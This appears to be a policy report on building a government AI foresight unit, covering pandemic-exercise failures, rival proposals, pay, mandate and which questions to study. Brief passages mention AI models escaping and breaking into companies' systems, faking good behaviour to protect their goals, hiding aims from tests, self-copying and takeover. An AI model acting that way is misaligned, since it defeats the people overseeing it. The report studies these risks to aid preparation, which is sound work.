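The American exercise came much closer to the Covid-19 pandemic. The US health department ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019, with nineteen federal departments and agencies and twelve states taking part. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the first American cases appeared in Chicago. The virus made 110 million Americans ill, put 7.7 million in need of hospital treatment and killed 586,000. Actual US deaths from Covid-19 passed 586,000 in May 2021.

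The participants discovered they did not know who was in charge. The health department was supposed to lead, but it lacked the money and some of the legal powers to direct other agencies, and its role overlapped with that of the federal emergency agency, FEMA. States were unsure how to ask for supplies, and American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or ventilators. In March 2020, during the first wave, the White House moved leadership of the real response from the health department to FEMA.

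The US government does not seem to have published a count of completed recommendations like the one for Cygnus. Few would have been completed in time, because the main part of the exercise took place in August 2019, a draft report circulated in October, and the virus reached the United States in January 2020. Five months was too short to build a mask factory, but the president could have quickly decided who would lead the response.

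By then the White House had also reorganised its own pandemic staff. Barack Obama's administration had created a directorate for global health security and biodefence in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged it with two directorates that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Its head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the White House.

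Beth Cameron, the original directorate's first head, wrote in March 2020 that closing it had slowed the response to Covid-19 because no senior official still worked on pandemics full time. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, publicly disagreed within days, saying that the experts had stayed and that combining the teams had reduced duplication.

Warnings still reached the White House after the merger. On 28 January 2020 Bolton's successor, Robert O'Brien, told Trump that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. The worst early delay came from faulty test kits at the federal disease control agency. A White House team could not have repaired the kits itself, but it might have noticed the problem sooner and pushed harder for tests from private laboratories. Britain was also slow, although it had not reorganised in this way. Cameron's claim that a senior,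 full-time official would have helped is plausible, but one pandemic is not enough evidence to establish how much.

Joe Biden restored the directorate in 2021, and Congress created a separate White House pandemic office the following year. By mid-2025 the second Trump administration had left that office almost without staff, although the law that created it remained in force. The Office of Technology Assessment had also lost its staff while its founding law stayed in force.

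### Which failure was it?

The table assigns each case to the failure that explains most of it. Most involve some of the others too.

| Case | Main failure | Why | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment on China | Imagined but not believed | Large changes in US strategy came many years after its first studies | Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took up money and attention |
| *Global Trends* on pandemics | Imagined but not believed | Readers treated a SARS-like pandemic as one remote possibility among many | President Bush had asked for $7.1 billion against pandemic influenza in 2005 |
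| Britain's influenza plan | Not imagined | No plan for a severe pandemic that the state would try to stop | Exercise Alice had considered a small coronavirus outbreak |
| Exercise Cygnus | Believed but nobody acted | 14 of 22 lessons unfinished in June 2020 | Finishing them would not have provided mass testing |
| Crimson Contagion | Believed but nobody acted | The dispute over leadership was known and unresolved | Only five months passed before the virus arrived |
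| White House pandemic directorate | Believed but nobody acted | The White House accepted the need for a senior official, then removed the post | The experts stayed, and the president received a warning in January |

Foresight units are most useful against failures of imagination. The British planners needed someone to ask what would happen if the next pandemic were not influenza and could be stopped. That takes a few good analysts with some freedom to raise unwelcome questions. Planning across many scenarios makes the question harder to forget. An AI unit that studied only cyberattacks, because they are already happening, would repeat the planners' mistake if a fall in tax revenue came first.

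Disbelief is harder to overcome, partly because it is often reasonable. In July 2009 British officials announced that swine flu could kill 65,000 people in the worst case, and it killed 457. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a different swine flu that never spread, and some developed a rare nerve disorder. Ministers who remember such episodes will discount the next warning. A unit can help by giving a probability with every worst case and recording its false alarms as carefully as its successes. Neither the Office of Net Assessment nor *Global Trends* did this in public.

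When people believe a warning and still don't act, more analysis won't help them. Acting on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus required a named official with money, a deadline and protection from being diverted to the next urgent task. A small foresight unit can't provide any of these and can only keep asking who is doing the work. A current British case to watch is the AI Security Institute's November letter, which the prime minister clearly took seriously, though he has not yet said what his Cabinet committee will do about it, or by when.

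## Setting the mandate, size, staff and place in government

The founder of a foresight unit can decide how long it lasts, whom it reports to, what it may see and publish, and who works there, but can't make ministers act on its warnings. Three recent proposals differ widely on these design choices.

### Three proposals

The most ambitious British plan is *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (2025), written for the think tank Policy Exchange by Ed de Minckwitz, a former Downing Street adviser. It would create an Office for Superintelligence, modelled on the Office for Budget Responsibility. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the office would give public bodies expert guidance and audit how well the government had prepared. A separate "superintelligence council" of AI ministers, one from each department, would write rolling five- and ten-year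 plans. The plan's endorsers include Kanishka Narayan, then an MP and now the AI minister.

The OBR is a good model for independence. It has a legal right to the information it needs from departments, and the chancellor can't appoint or dismiss its head without the consent of a committee of MPs. An office that told ministers they were unprepared would need both protections. But the OBR also earns trust by publishing forecasts that anyone can later compare with the outcome, and there is no comparable measure of a government's readiness for superintelligence. The OBR doesn't advise departments, whereas the new office would advise them and then audit the result, so it would have a reason to overlook failures caused by its own guidance. Leaving the guidance to the technology department would remove this conflict of interest.

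The America First Policy Institute would instead add a "frontier analysis unit" to CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models. AI companies could voluntarily send the unit confidential reports on where the technology is heading. The unit would analyse these reports and help decide what US intelligence agencies should find out about foreign AI. Every quarter it would send a report with a secret annex to the national security adviser, the director of national intelligence, Cabinet secretaries and the leaders of the congressional committees on intelligence and China.

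This proposal is the most precise about who will read the work and when, and quarterly reports are frequent enough to keep up with the technology. But its subject, competition between the United States and its adversaries, is much narrower, so the reports sent to the treasury secretary might contain nothing about payroll taxes.

Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a single report instead of a unit. They want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report, ideally finished within six months. Their model is the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank. The lead author would need technical credibility and the highest political standing, would report directly to the Commission president, and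 would present the conclusions to Europe's national leaders at a special event.

Draghi had a team of 11 Commission experts and consulted prominent academics. The AGI team would combine AI researchers, economists, security experts and lawyers, and Negele and colleagues think it might have to pay them several times the normal EU salary. Its report would specify who should take each step and by when. The EU's annual foresight report looks 10 to 20 years ahead and usually leaves such choices open.

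| | Office for Superintelligence | Frontier analysis unit | AGI Preparedness Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Standing watchdog | Permanent part of CAISI | One report, ideally in six months |
| Main task | Guide public bodies and audit their readiness | Track AI competition with rival states | Plan how Europe should prepare for AGI |
| Source of independence | A legal model borrowed from the OBR | A new law, if Congress passes one | The lead author's stature and freedom |
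| Main weakness | Audits departments that followed its own advice | Leaves out taxes, benefits and schools | The team leaves when the work of preparing begins |

### One report or a standing unit

A single report can attract someone of Draghi's stature, who would be unlikely to run a team of twelve for ten years. Its authors can recommend unpopular measures without worrying about next year's budget. Negele and colleagues also argue that Europe may get only a few chances to act, so it should analyse the whole situation first. Otherwise it might waste hundreds of billions of euros on data centres if the technology changes direction.

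A change of direction would make the report obsolete as well. Negele and colleagues finished their research about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A finished report also leaves nobody in place to press for action. A year after Draghi's report, the EU had fully carried out only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations, or 11.2 per cent, according to a count cited by Negele and colleagues. One year is short for European lawmaking, and Negele and colleagues argue that the report still changed how the EU debates competitiveness. But a government that has to revise its plans every few months needs staff who stay on after a report is finished.

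A founder can set up a standing unit and make a six-month report its first task. A well-known outsider could lead the report and then leave, while the staff keep it up to date.

### Where to put the unit

A unit at the centre of government hears about decisions early enough to influence them. But it also gets pulled into urgent work and may lose its standing when its patron leaves.

CAISI has had trouble both at a distance from the White House and close to it. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and its technical staff are among the best in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But nobody in the government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models a few days before the administration restricted their export, with little effect on the decision. In October 2026 the White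 House planned to bring three of CAISI's senior officials under its control, and an official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November the staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An informal arrangement is probably the worst kind, because it gives the White House influence over the staff but gives them no right to be heard.

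Britain's AI Security Institute has gained influence partly through its staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. A foresight unit could copy this by having its head attend the meetings where ministers discuss AI, though such links may not last when personnel change.

A science office has permanent specialists who are used to presenting evidence without defending a policy, but departments can treat its papers as background reading. A finance ministry has good economists, and other departments answer its questions because it controls their budgets. But it would have to pay for any preparations, so it has a reason to prefer conclusions that require little spending. Colleagues may also see its scenarios as a prelude to cuts, as British ministers did in 1982.

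A unit in a security service can protect company secrets and read intelligence on foreign AI. But its analysts would naturally study attacks first, and officials who plan schools might not have clearance to read the results. A unit in parliament would have the most freedom to criticise ministers, but it would see fewer confidential papers and could not easily summon officials to an exercise.

In Britain, the best place for a foresight unit is probably beside the civil servants who support the Cabinet, away from the prime minister's political advisers and working mainly for the Cabinet committee on AI. New American presidents replace most senior White House staff, so a US unit may last longer inside a department, if it has guaranteed access to top officials. IFP, the think tank that published Fist and colleagues' recommendations, wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or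 Cabinet-level official. A couple of analysts at GAO, Congress's auditor, could check the unit's work from outside.

### Statute or executive order

A president or prime minister can create a unit within weeks by executive order or announcement, and a successor can end it as quickly. The US Cyber Safety Review Board began with an executive order in 2021. It investigated major hacks and published a report describing Microsoft's security culture as "inadequate". In early 2025 the new administration dismissed its members, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the defence think tank CNAS.

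Uncertainty can also harm a body while it still exists. The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which studies how adversaries might use AI and other technologies, is not established by law either. The America First Policy Institute believes this makes it harder for the bureau to hire and get funding, but gives no figures for either.

A statute is useful mainly for settling what happens when the unit disagrees with ministers. It can fix the head's term, give the unit access to official information and require publication. It doesn't guarantee survival, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed. Because a statute takes time to pass, a sensible founder would open the unit by ministerial decision and ask the legislature to enact those three provisions before the next election.

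### Public or secret work

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and makes it harder for ministers to quietly ignore a finding. It also protects the staff, since a minister who wants to dismiss a published study has to argue against its findings. CAISI lost this protection in June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models, Transformer reported. In November the centre still wasn't publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

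Some work has to stay secret, at least for a while. If a unit published a draft tax on computing power, companies could move their data centres before parliament voted. AI companies won't share their research plans if rivals can read them. Ministers also need time to study options in private, which they lose if the options leak, as the British Cabinet papers did in 1982.

The unit should therefore publish by default after a short delay, and keep secrets in an unpublished annex. The America First Policy Institute's quarterly report also has a secret annex, but its main text goes only to senior officials and members of Congress. A shorter public version would let economists and engineers outside government correct the report.

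### A narrow or a broad remit

The case for a narrow remit is that it lets a small team say something useful. Negele and colleagues think Draghi's report could analyse root causes and make politically difficult proposals because it kept to competitiveness. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, from the newsletter britishprogress, argues that the prime minister's AI Taskforce should concentrate on securing long-term British access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament.

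CAISI, by contrast, has a broad mandate and a small staff. The America First Policy Institute lists six tasks from the commerce secretary and another fifteen from the White House's AI plan, ranging from tests for biological weapons risks to an AI hackathon. CAISI has 20 to 30 employees, or roughly one per task.

A foresight unit with a narrow subject may prepare for the wrong danger, as Britain did when it planned for influenza before Covid-19. A unit told to study only access to AI models would have no reason to look at pensions. It is better to limit what the unit produces than what it studies. It can look at any part of society that AI might change, as long as it always reports what the state has to prepare and when the state must start.

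### A Pentagon office with too few people

A good remit achieves little if nobody has the time to carry it out. The job of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is to help the armed forces adopt AI systems that are safe and that soldiers can trust. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports auditors' findings on the division's work.

The division had permission to hire ten people in 2023. In February 2026 only three of those posts were filled, although the department reported 378 uses of AI that month. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 tasks that a 2022 plan set for the department were still incomplete in April 2026.

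The division was also responsible for a council where the military services and defence agencies could solve common problems. The council stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. Officials said that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings. During the gap, four of the ten defence organisations that GAO surveyed ran into difficulties that the council might have eased. The council still has no charter that sets out its members' duties or how often they must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

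The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage. Dealing with the shortage matters more, because a charter that requires meetings wouldn't give three busy people time to prepare for them. GAO's findings show how easily routine coordination stops when a small team gets more urgent work, though they don't prove that the empty posts caused the unfinished tasks, many of which belonged to other parts of the Pentagon.

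Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation of the Pentagon's main AI office, to which the division belongs. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when a memo placed it under the research chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

The office's authority had been unclear for years. Two of its founding documents were still drafts in June 2024, about two years after it opened, and the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the rest of the department was unclear about what the office was responsible for. The responsible-AI guidelines also have little formal weight. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, called them "a memo",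 not a department instruction.

The founder of a foresight unit should get the mandate signed before the first employee starts, and require a public warning if too many posts stay empty.

### Pay, shares and secondments

CAISI's budget is the closest American guide to the cost of technical staff. CAISI received $10 million in each budget year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, which matches the America First Policy Institute's total of $30 million since 2024. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously in June would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, and IFP recommends at least $84 million and 184 staff. Those larger sums would pay for testing AI models, which a foresight unit should leave to others.

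Federal pay caps are below typical salaries at leading AI companies. Most US civil servants could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, or $250,600 with bonuses. The America First Policy Institute reports that the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns over $500,000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, even new PhDs often receive twice the usual federal cap when they join an AI company. An engineer earning $500,000 who took a government job at $195,200 for two years would give up about $610,000.

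Shareholdings are a further obstacle to recruiting from AI companies. Officials may not work on matters that affect their own investments, so these recruits often have to sell most of their shares in technology firms. The rule drives away some good candidates, but a foresight unit should keep it, because an analyst who advises on taxing AI profits, for example, should not own a large stake in an AI company.

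US agencies can also borrow staff from universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and share the cost with the employer. The Pentagon has an exchange scheme for people from private companies, which the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend to other departments. "Special government employees" may work up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. The US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that many people would consider a short period in government.

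Economists, lawyers and welfare experts can join through any of these routes with few problems. Hiring someone who still works for an AI company is harder, because that person might work for the unit 130 days a year, read rivals' confidential plans, and then return to an employer that would benefit from knowing them. Negele and colleagues want people from leading AI companies on their team because much of the best knowledge is there. A unit can get most of the benefit by interviewing current employees or hiring former ones.

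Former employment can cause political trouble too. The administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director because of his ties to the company. The centre lost three directors in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Published conflict-of-interest rules would have given Burns a standard to point to, though they would not have stopped a determined White House.

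### A unit of twelve people

The table shows one possible team at three sizes. Staff costs follow the method in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which assumes a salary of $190,000 and adds 80 per cent for benefits and overheads, for a total of $342,000 per person. The other amounts are rough estimates.

| | 5 people | 12 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and deputies | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI researchers | 1 | 2 | 6 |
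| Forecasters and data analysts | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Economists | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Specialists in benefits, schools and health | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Security analysts | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Lawyers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Scenario and exercise designers | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Officials on loan from departments | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Editing and administration | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Staff cost | $1.7m | $4.1m | $13.7m |
| Outside research | $0.5m | $1.0m | $4.0m |
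| Computing | $0.1m | $0.3m | $1.5m |
| Exercises and travel | $0.1m | $0.3m | $1.0m |
| Total per year | $2.4m | $5.7m | $20.2m |
| Large studies per year, at most | 2 | 6 | 20 |

Only three of the twelve staff work mainly on AI and forecasting. The others know about taxes, benefits, security, law or how departments work, because the unit's main job is to find out how a change in AI would affect those areas. The two AI researchers must be able to tell when a company's forecast is implausible, but they don't need to build models.

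The unit can afford industry pay because it has so few technical posts. Raising the two researchers' pay from $190,000 to $500,000 each would cost about $0.8 million a year with benefits, or 14 per cent of the budget. The obstacle is the pay cap, but the US personnel office can already grant exceptions for critical posts.

The computing budget pays for commercial AI models that scan the news, run economic simulations and check calculations. The unit should buy from at least two companies, since it may have to write something unwelcome about one of them. It must not put one company's confidential plans into a model that a rival runs. It needs to handle that material with a downloaded model on its own secure computer.

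The number of studies the unit can finish depends on how many days its staff work. Twelve people working 220 days each provide 2,640 days a year. If a fifth of that time goes to horizon scanning and revising old studies, and another fifth to urgent requests from ministers, 1,584 days remain. A large study that takes three people 90 days each uses 270 days, so the unit can finish nearly six a year. The true number will be lower, because the head and the administrator will spend little time on studies.

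Ministers will want more help than this, so the head has to be free to refuse some work. The unit should not test AI models, manage incidents, introduce AI into public services, write speeches or draft the government's AI strategy. Other bodies already do these jobs, and each job would quickly take up several of the twelve staff. The unit should also refuse money from AI companies and any request to change a finding to match announced policy.

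A team of five costs less than half as much but has no lawyer, no security analyst and nobody who knows the benefits system. It can handle one or two questions a year if it buys most of the expertise from outside. If one person resigns, the team loses a fifth of its staff and possibly all of its knowledge of AI. Five people are enough to serve a Cabinet committee when other bodies already do the research, as in Britain, or to test whether ministers want such work.

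A unit of forty can study many questions at once, with specialists in each. But few Cabinets would read twenty large studies a year, let alone act on them. The staff would also find it harder to learn from each other. Forty people make 780 possible pairs, compared with 66 for twelve people, who can easily know what every colleague is doing. In the United States, a unit of forty would have more staff than CAISI and twice CAISI's current budget, which would make it an obvious target for cuts. A founder would do better to start with twelve and hire more only if ministers keep asking for studies the unit has no time to write.

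### A draft mandate

Access to companies is the hardest part of the mandate to write, because most of what a unit would like to know is private. IFP's list includes how far companies' unreleased models surpass their public ones, how much of their research is now done by AI, and how the number of human researchers they employ is changing. Few laws require companies to disclose any of this. According to IFP, California's and New York's laws on advanced AI would not even have forced OpenAI to reveal that its models had escaped and broken into other companies' systems. Proposed federal laws would require companies to report incidents and some risks, but not most of what is on IFP's list.

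The unit will probably learn more from voluntary access, combined with results from the safety institute's tests, than from a legal power to demand information. It mostly needs candid guesses about the future, which a company's lawyers would remove from any compulsory answer. The Cyber Safety Review Board lacked such a power, and companies became reluctant to help when it investigated Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, but the board was looking for someone's mistakes.

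This draft is for a parliamentary system and would need a law behind points 3 and 6:

1. The unit studies how AI could change society over the next 20 years and advises the Cabinet on what the state must prepare, and by when. It does not regulate, test models, run programmes or defend policy.
2. The head chooses the questions after consulting ministers and parliament. Urgent requests may take up to a fifth of staff time.
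3. Departments give the unit the information it reasonably needs within 20 working days, or explain a refusal in writing to the head of the civil service.
4. The unit may receive confidential information from AI companies. It may not share it with other companies or use it for enforcement, except to prevent serious and imminent harm. It checks important company forecasts against independent evidence.
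5. Staff hold no shares or options in AI companies and publish their interests. Anyone whom an AI company still employs may give evidence to the unit but may not join it.
6. The head serves one five-year term. Ministers may dismiss the head only for misconduct or incapacity, with the consent of a parliamentary committee.
7. The unit publishes each study 60 days after ministers receive it. Ministers may correct facts but not conclusions. The unit may withhold secrets if it discloses that it has done so. Staff may publish a signed dissent.
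8. Ministers answer each study in writing. If a third of posts stay empty for six months, the head informs parliament.

Ministers will probably resist point 7 most, since it sets a date after which they can no longer hold back bad news. A founder who has to bargain could accept a longer delay before publication, but not a ministerial veto. In the United States, the courts may not uphold limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, so a unit there would have to rely more on its right to publish.

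## Choosing the questions the unit should examine

A unit of twelve people can finish at most about six large studies a year, so its head will have to turn down most of the questions people propose. Many will also be too vague to study. For example, the whole staff could spend a year on "How will AI change society?" without helping a minister decide anything.

### Five tests for a good question

The unit should choose questions whose answers would affect a decision. The head of the unit can check this by writing down two opposite answers and asking the responsible minister what they would do in each case. "When will AGI arrive?" often fails this test. If a minister would draft a wage-insurance bill now whether the answer was 2030 or 2038, they don't need the date. "Will payroll taxes still raise enough in 2040 to justify a new computer system for collecting them?" passes, because the finance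 ministry has to decide whether to buy the system.

The unit's own government must also be able to make the decision. The Portuguese government, for example, can decide how many American AI companies supply its hospitals, but not how fast those companies develop AI. A question about what "the world" should do usually needs rewriting around something the unit's own government controls.

The third test is whether preparation takes longer than the likely warning time. If it does, as with the wage-insurance scheme described earlier, work has to start before anyone is sure it is needed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought examine which problems people can safely leave for later. They think AI may soon cause an "intelligence explosion", speeding up research so much that a century of technological progress happens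 in a decade. They also think later AI systems could help with many of the resulting problems. Spending much more on searching for new drugs by hand, for example, makes little sense if AI will soon do it far faster. But some problems will arrive before AI can help with them, and some opportunities will close first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

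The same reasoning applies to a unit that doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. A question can wait if officials will know much more in three years and will still have time to act.

Next, the head should check that nobody else is answering the question. Usually somebody is answering part of it. For example, a safety institute may already study whether people can keep control of a model. The unit can then work on what ministers would do if people could not.

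Finally, evidence must be able to change the answer. The unit can test this by asking two people who disagree what each would have to observe to change their mind. Both should be able to name a figure if the question is whether laid-off accountants find new jobs, but they may be unable to name anything if it is whether a life without paid work can be a good one.

A question that fails a test may still be worth examining later or elsewhere. If preparation is quick, the unit can set the question aside and review it each year. If people disagree about values, parliament is better suited to debate the question than a team of analysts.

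However, the tests favour questions that fit an existing minister's job, and some important changes may fit nobody's. For example, it is hard to name a minister who would decide whether an AI system can suffer. The unit's head could reserve one of the six yearly studies for a question that no minister is responsible for, and use it partly to find out who should be.

### Eight groups of questions

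The sixteen questions below would take a unit of twelve nearly three years, so they are a stock to choose from.

| Group | Two questions a unit could study |
|---|---|
| Income, work and taxation | How could the state replace the lost revenue if labour's share of income fell by ten percentage points in five years? If wages stop rising while the economy grows, by how much should pensions and benefits rise? |
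| Concentration of power in companies or the state | Which public services would stop within a week if one AI company withdrew its models? What should an AI system working for the police or the army do when it receives an unlawful order? |
| Democracy, courts and public administration | How would tribunals cope if AI let every claimant file a well-argued appeal for free? Which decisions about a person must an official be able to explain and reverse without AI? |
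| War, deterrence and relations between states | Could the armed forces still respond to a cyberattack that disabled their networks in the first hour? Would a threat to withhold chipmaking machines protect Europe's supply of AI chips, or provoke a cut-off? |
| Loss of human control over AI | Which test result should make the government stop using a model that its own departments rely on? Who would lead the response if a model copied itself onto computers in several countries? |
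| Speed of decisions | Which emergency decisions could ministers delegate in advance, and for how long? What evidence should start a faster procedure, and what should end it? |
| Legal and moral status of AI systems | Who pays when an AI agent causes damage and nobody can find its owner? Should the law let companies train AI systems to deny that they have feelings? |
| Purpose and social ties | Do people who lose their jobs to AI do better with a guaranteed job, or with the same money and no job? Should schools discourage AI companions if the children who use them see their friends less? |

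Questions about income are hard mainly because the answers depend so much on the pace of change. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner point out that when demand for a skill declines gradually, some workers retire and new ones train for something else, whereas a sharp drop puts many people out of work at once. The rules for raising benefits also assume a normal economy. Britain's state pension rises each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. If wages did not rise for a decade while AI made the economy grow, pensions would keep rising relative to the wages of the people paying for them. Most working-age benefits rise only with prices by default, and the OBR calculates that on this basis they would lose more than half their value relative to earnings by 2075–76. Which rule is fair depends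 on whether wages have stopped rising permanently, and nobody will know that at the time.

Power is a difficult subject because the people who would have to limit it may gain from it. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a loyal automated army would remove this check. They also think it is easiest to agree on limits early. Almost everyone in the United States would probably agree now that no single person should be able to seize the government, but anyone who later expects to control such an army will have a reason to object. Similarly, an interior minister may be the wrong person to commission a study of how police AI should respond to unlawful orders, because the minister could gain power if the AI obeyed them.

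A tribunal that decides 50,000 appeals a year would add 100,000 cases to its backlog every year if free AI lawyers tripled the number of appeals. Negele and colleagues also mention companies using AGI to file lawsuits automatically. AI judges could clear the backlog, but a claimant who loses might not accept a decision that no person has read. A trial could measure whether the AI's decisions were accurate, but it would be a weaker test of whether the public would regard them as legitimate. The effect of AI on public debate is just as uncertain. Its persuasive skill could spread lies, but in one experiment short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent for a couple of months.

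Questions about war depend on how governments would behave as well as on the facts about AI. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that what rivals believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its enemy was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack first. Europe might bargain by threatening to withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips, on which the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly. Whether the threat would work depends on how Washington would react, and officials can't test that without making the threat.

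Loss of control is hard to study because a system that hides its aims could pass its tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite early experiments in which language models appeared to fake good behaviour to protect their long-run goals. Measures to prevent loss of control can also make other dangers worse. In an interview with RAND, Mitre said a moratorium until people are certain they can control AI would deal with the risk of a rogue system, but might let China or another country race ahead.

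Acting quickly also has risks. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the defence analyst Paul Scharre compared AI in war with automated share trading, where prices can crash before a person can intervene. He asked whether a "flash war" could escalate in the same way. Civilian decisions have the opposite problem, since European laws often take years. Negele and colleagues suggest possible triggers for faster procedures, such as AI models that work alone on month-long tasks or widespread disruption of the labour market. But a fast procedure saves time mostly by leaving out consultation and scrutiny, and officials who find it convenient may keep using it after the emergency.

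Lawyers can make progress on who pays for damage by AI agents, perhaps by requiring insurance before an agent may sign contracts. Whether AI systems deserve moral consideration is a much harder question, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness and the systems' own statements are poor evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that companies selling AI companions profit if the systems seem to have feelings, while companies selling AI workers profit if the systems deny having any. Even if a government decided that AI systems deserved political rights, "one AI instance, one vote" would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest.

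Economists have defined part of people's sense of purpose precisely enough for a government unit to study it. Korinek and Lockwood cite research showing that, if the economic value of labour collapses, paying people only on condition that they work makes sense only if work benefits them in ways they don't take into account. A trial could test for such benefits by offering some laid-off workers a guaranteed job and others the same money without one, then comparing their health and friendships after three years. The results might not apply to a society where most people had stopped working, because someone who is unemployed among working neighbours may be lonelier than someone whose neighbours are also free all day.

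### Three published lists

A founder does not have to start from nothing. The shortest of three well-known lists is RAND's. Mitre began with a scenario in which an AI company announces a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. Mitre and a colleague, Joel Predd, identify five problems that AGI would create for national security:

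1. One country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables every means of responding to it.
2. The balance of power might shift as some countries adopt AGI faster than others.
3. AI might explain to people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons.
4. AI systems might become independent actors that people can't control.
5. The race to build AGI might itself lead to war.

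The list is mainly useful for spotting plans that solve one problem by making another worse. A crash programme to build AGI first, for example, would help with the first problem but worsen the fifth.

Negele and colleagues propose a much longer list for a European AGI Preparedness Report. It has about thirty entries, many containing several questions, under three headings: how Europe can gain economically without depending on foreign powers, how its institutions and societies can adapt, and how it can help keep the world stable. A team that had to report within six months and took the entries in turn would have less than a week for each. The most useful entries already contain a choice, such as which public services need AI that Europe fully controls and which can safely buy it from abroad.

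MacAskill and Moorhouse cover the widest range. Their "grand challenges" include AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power, values that nobody can later change, the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space, and damage to public reasoning. They also count the benefits of abundance as a challenge, because a government could fail to secure or share them.

| Group | Mitre | Negele and colleagues | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
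|---|---|---|---|
| Income, work and taxation | Absent | Covered, including lost tax revenue | Mostly as a cause of concentrated wealth |
| Concentration of power | Between states only | Private wealth and democratic checks | A main subject |
| Democracy, courts and administration | Absent | Democratic checks and the enforcement of AI law | Public reasoning and officials' use of AI |
| War and relations between states | The main subject | A main subject | Covered |
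| Loss of control | Covered | As one kind of emergency | Named, but mostly left to other work |
| Speed of decisions | As a risk of miscalculation | Covered, including triggers | Covered |
| Legal and moral status | AI as an actor, not as a holder of rights | Absent | A main subject |
| Purpose and social ties | Absent | Absent | Touched on briefly |

Most of the gaps reflect the readers each list was written for. Mitre was addressing senators responsible for cybersecurity, so a question about pensions would have been irrelevant. A later RAND paper (2026) describes competition between nations as five related races, including one to adopt AI throughout the economy, so RAND's own view has widened. Negele and colleagues wrote for the European Commission, whose most pressing worry is dependence on American technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse were considering the whole future of civilisation,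 and many of the challenges they list are not clearly the responsibility of any government department.

A unit that combined all three lists would still have almost no questions about people's purpose and social ties, and few about the routine work of the state, such as how to raise pensions or run tribunals. Officials who do that work could supply questions about it.

### Making one question usable

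The unit can improve the question "What happens to tax?" by choosing a specific shock and calculating what it would cost. The original wording is a natural first question, but a poor one to study because it doesn't specify an event, its size or a decision.

Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of a country's income and owners of capital receive the other 40. The state takes 30 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income, so it collects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 15 = 24 per cent of national income. If labour's share falls to 50 per cent, the state collects 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 15 = 22.5 per cent. National income would then have to grow by about 6.7 per cent (24 ÷ 22.5 = 1.067) for the state to collect as much money as before.

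Each percentage point of national income that moves from labour to capital costs the state 0.15 per cent of national income, because the two tax rates differ by 15 percentage points. The loss depends only on this difference. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* puts the average tax on labour across the OECD at 34.9 per cent, so the 30 per cent in the example is a little low.

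The calculation assumes that tax rates stay the same, that the state can tax all the extra profit, and that the state spends nothing more on people who lose their jobs. The calculation also leaves out consumption taxes. Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

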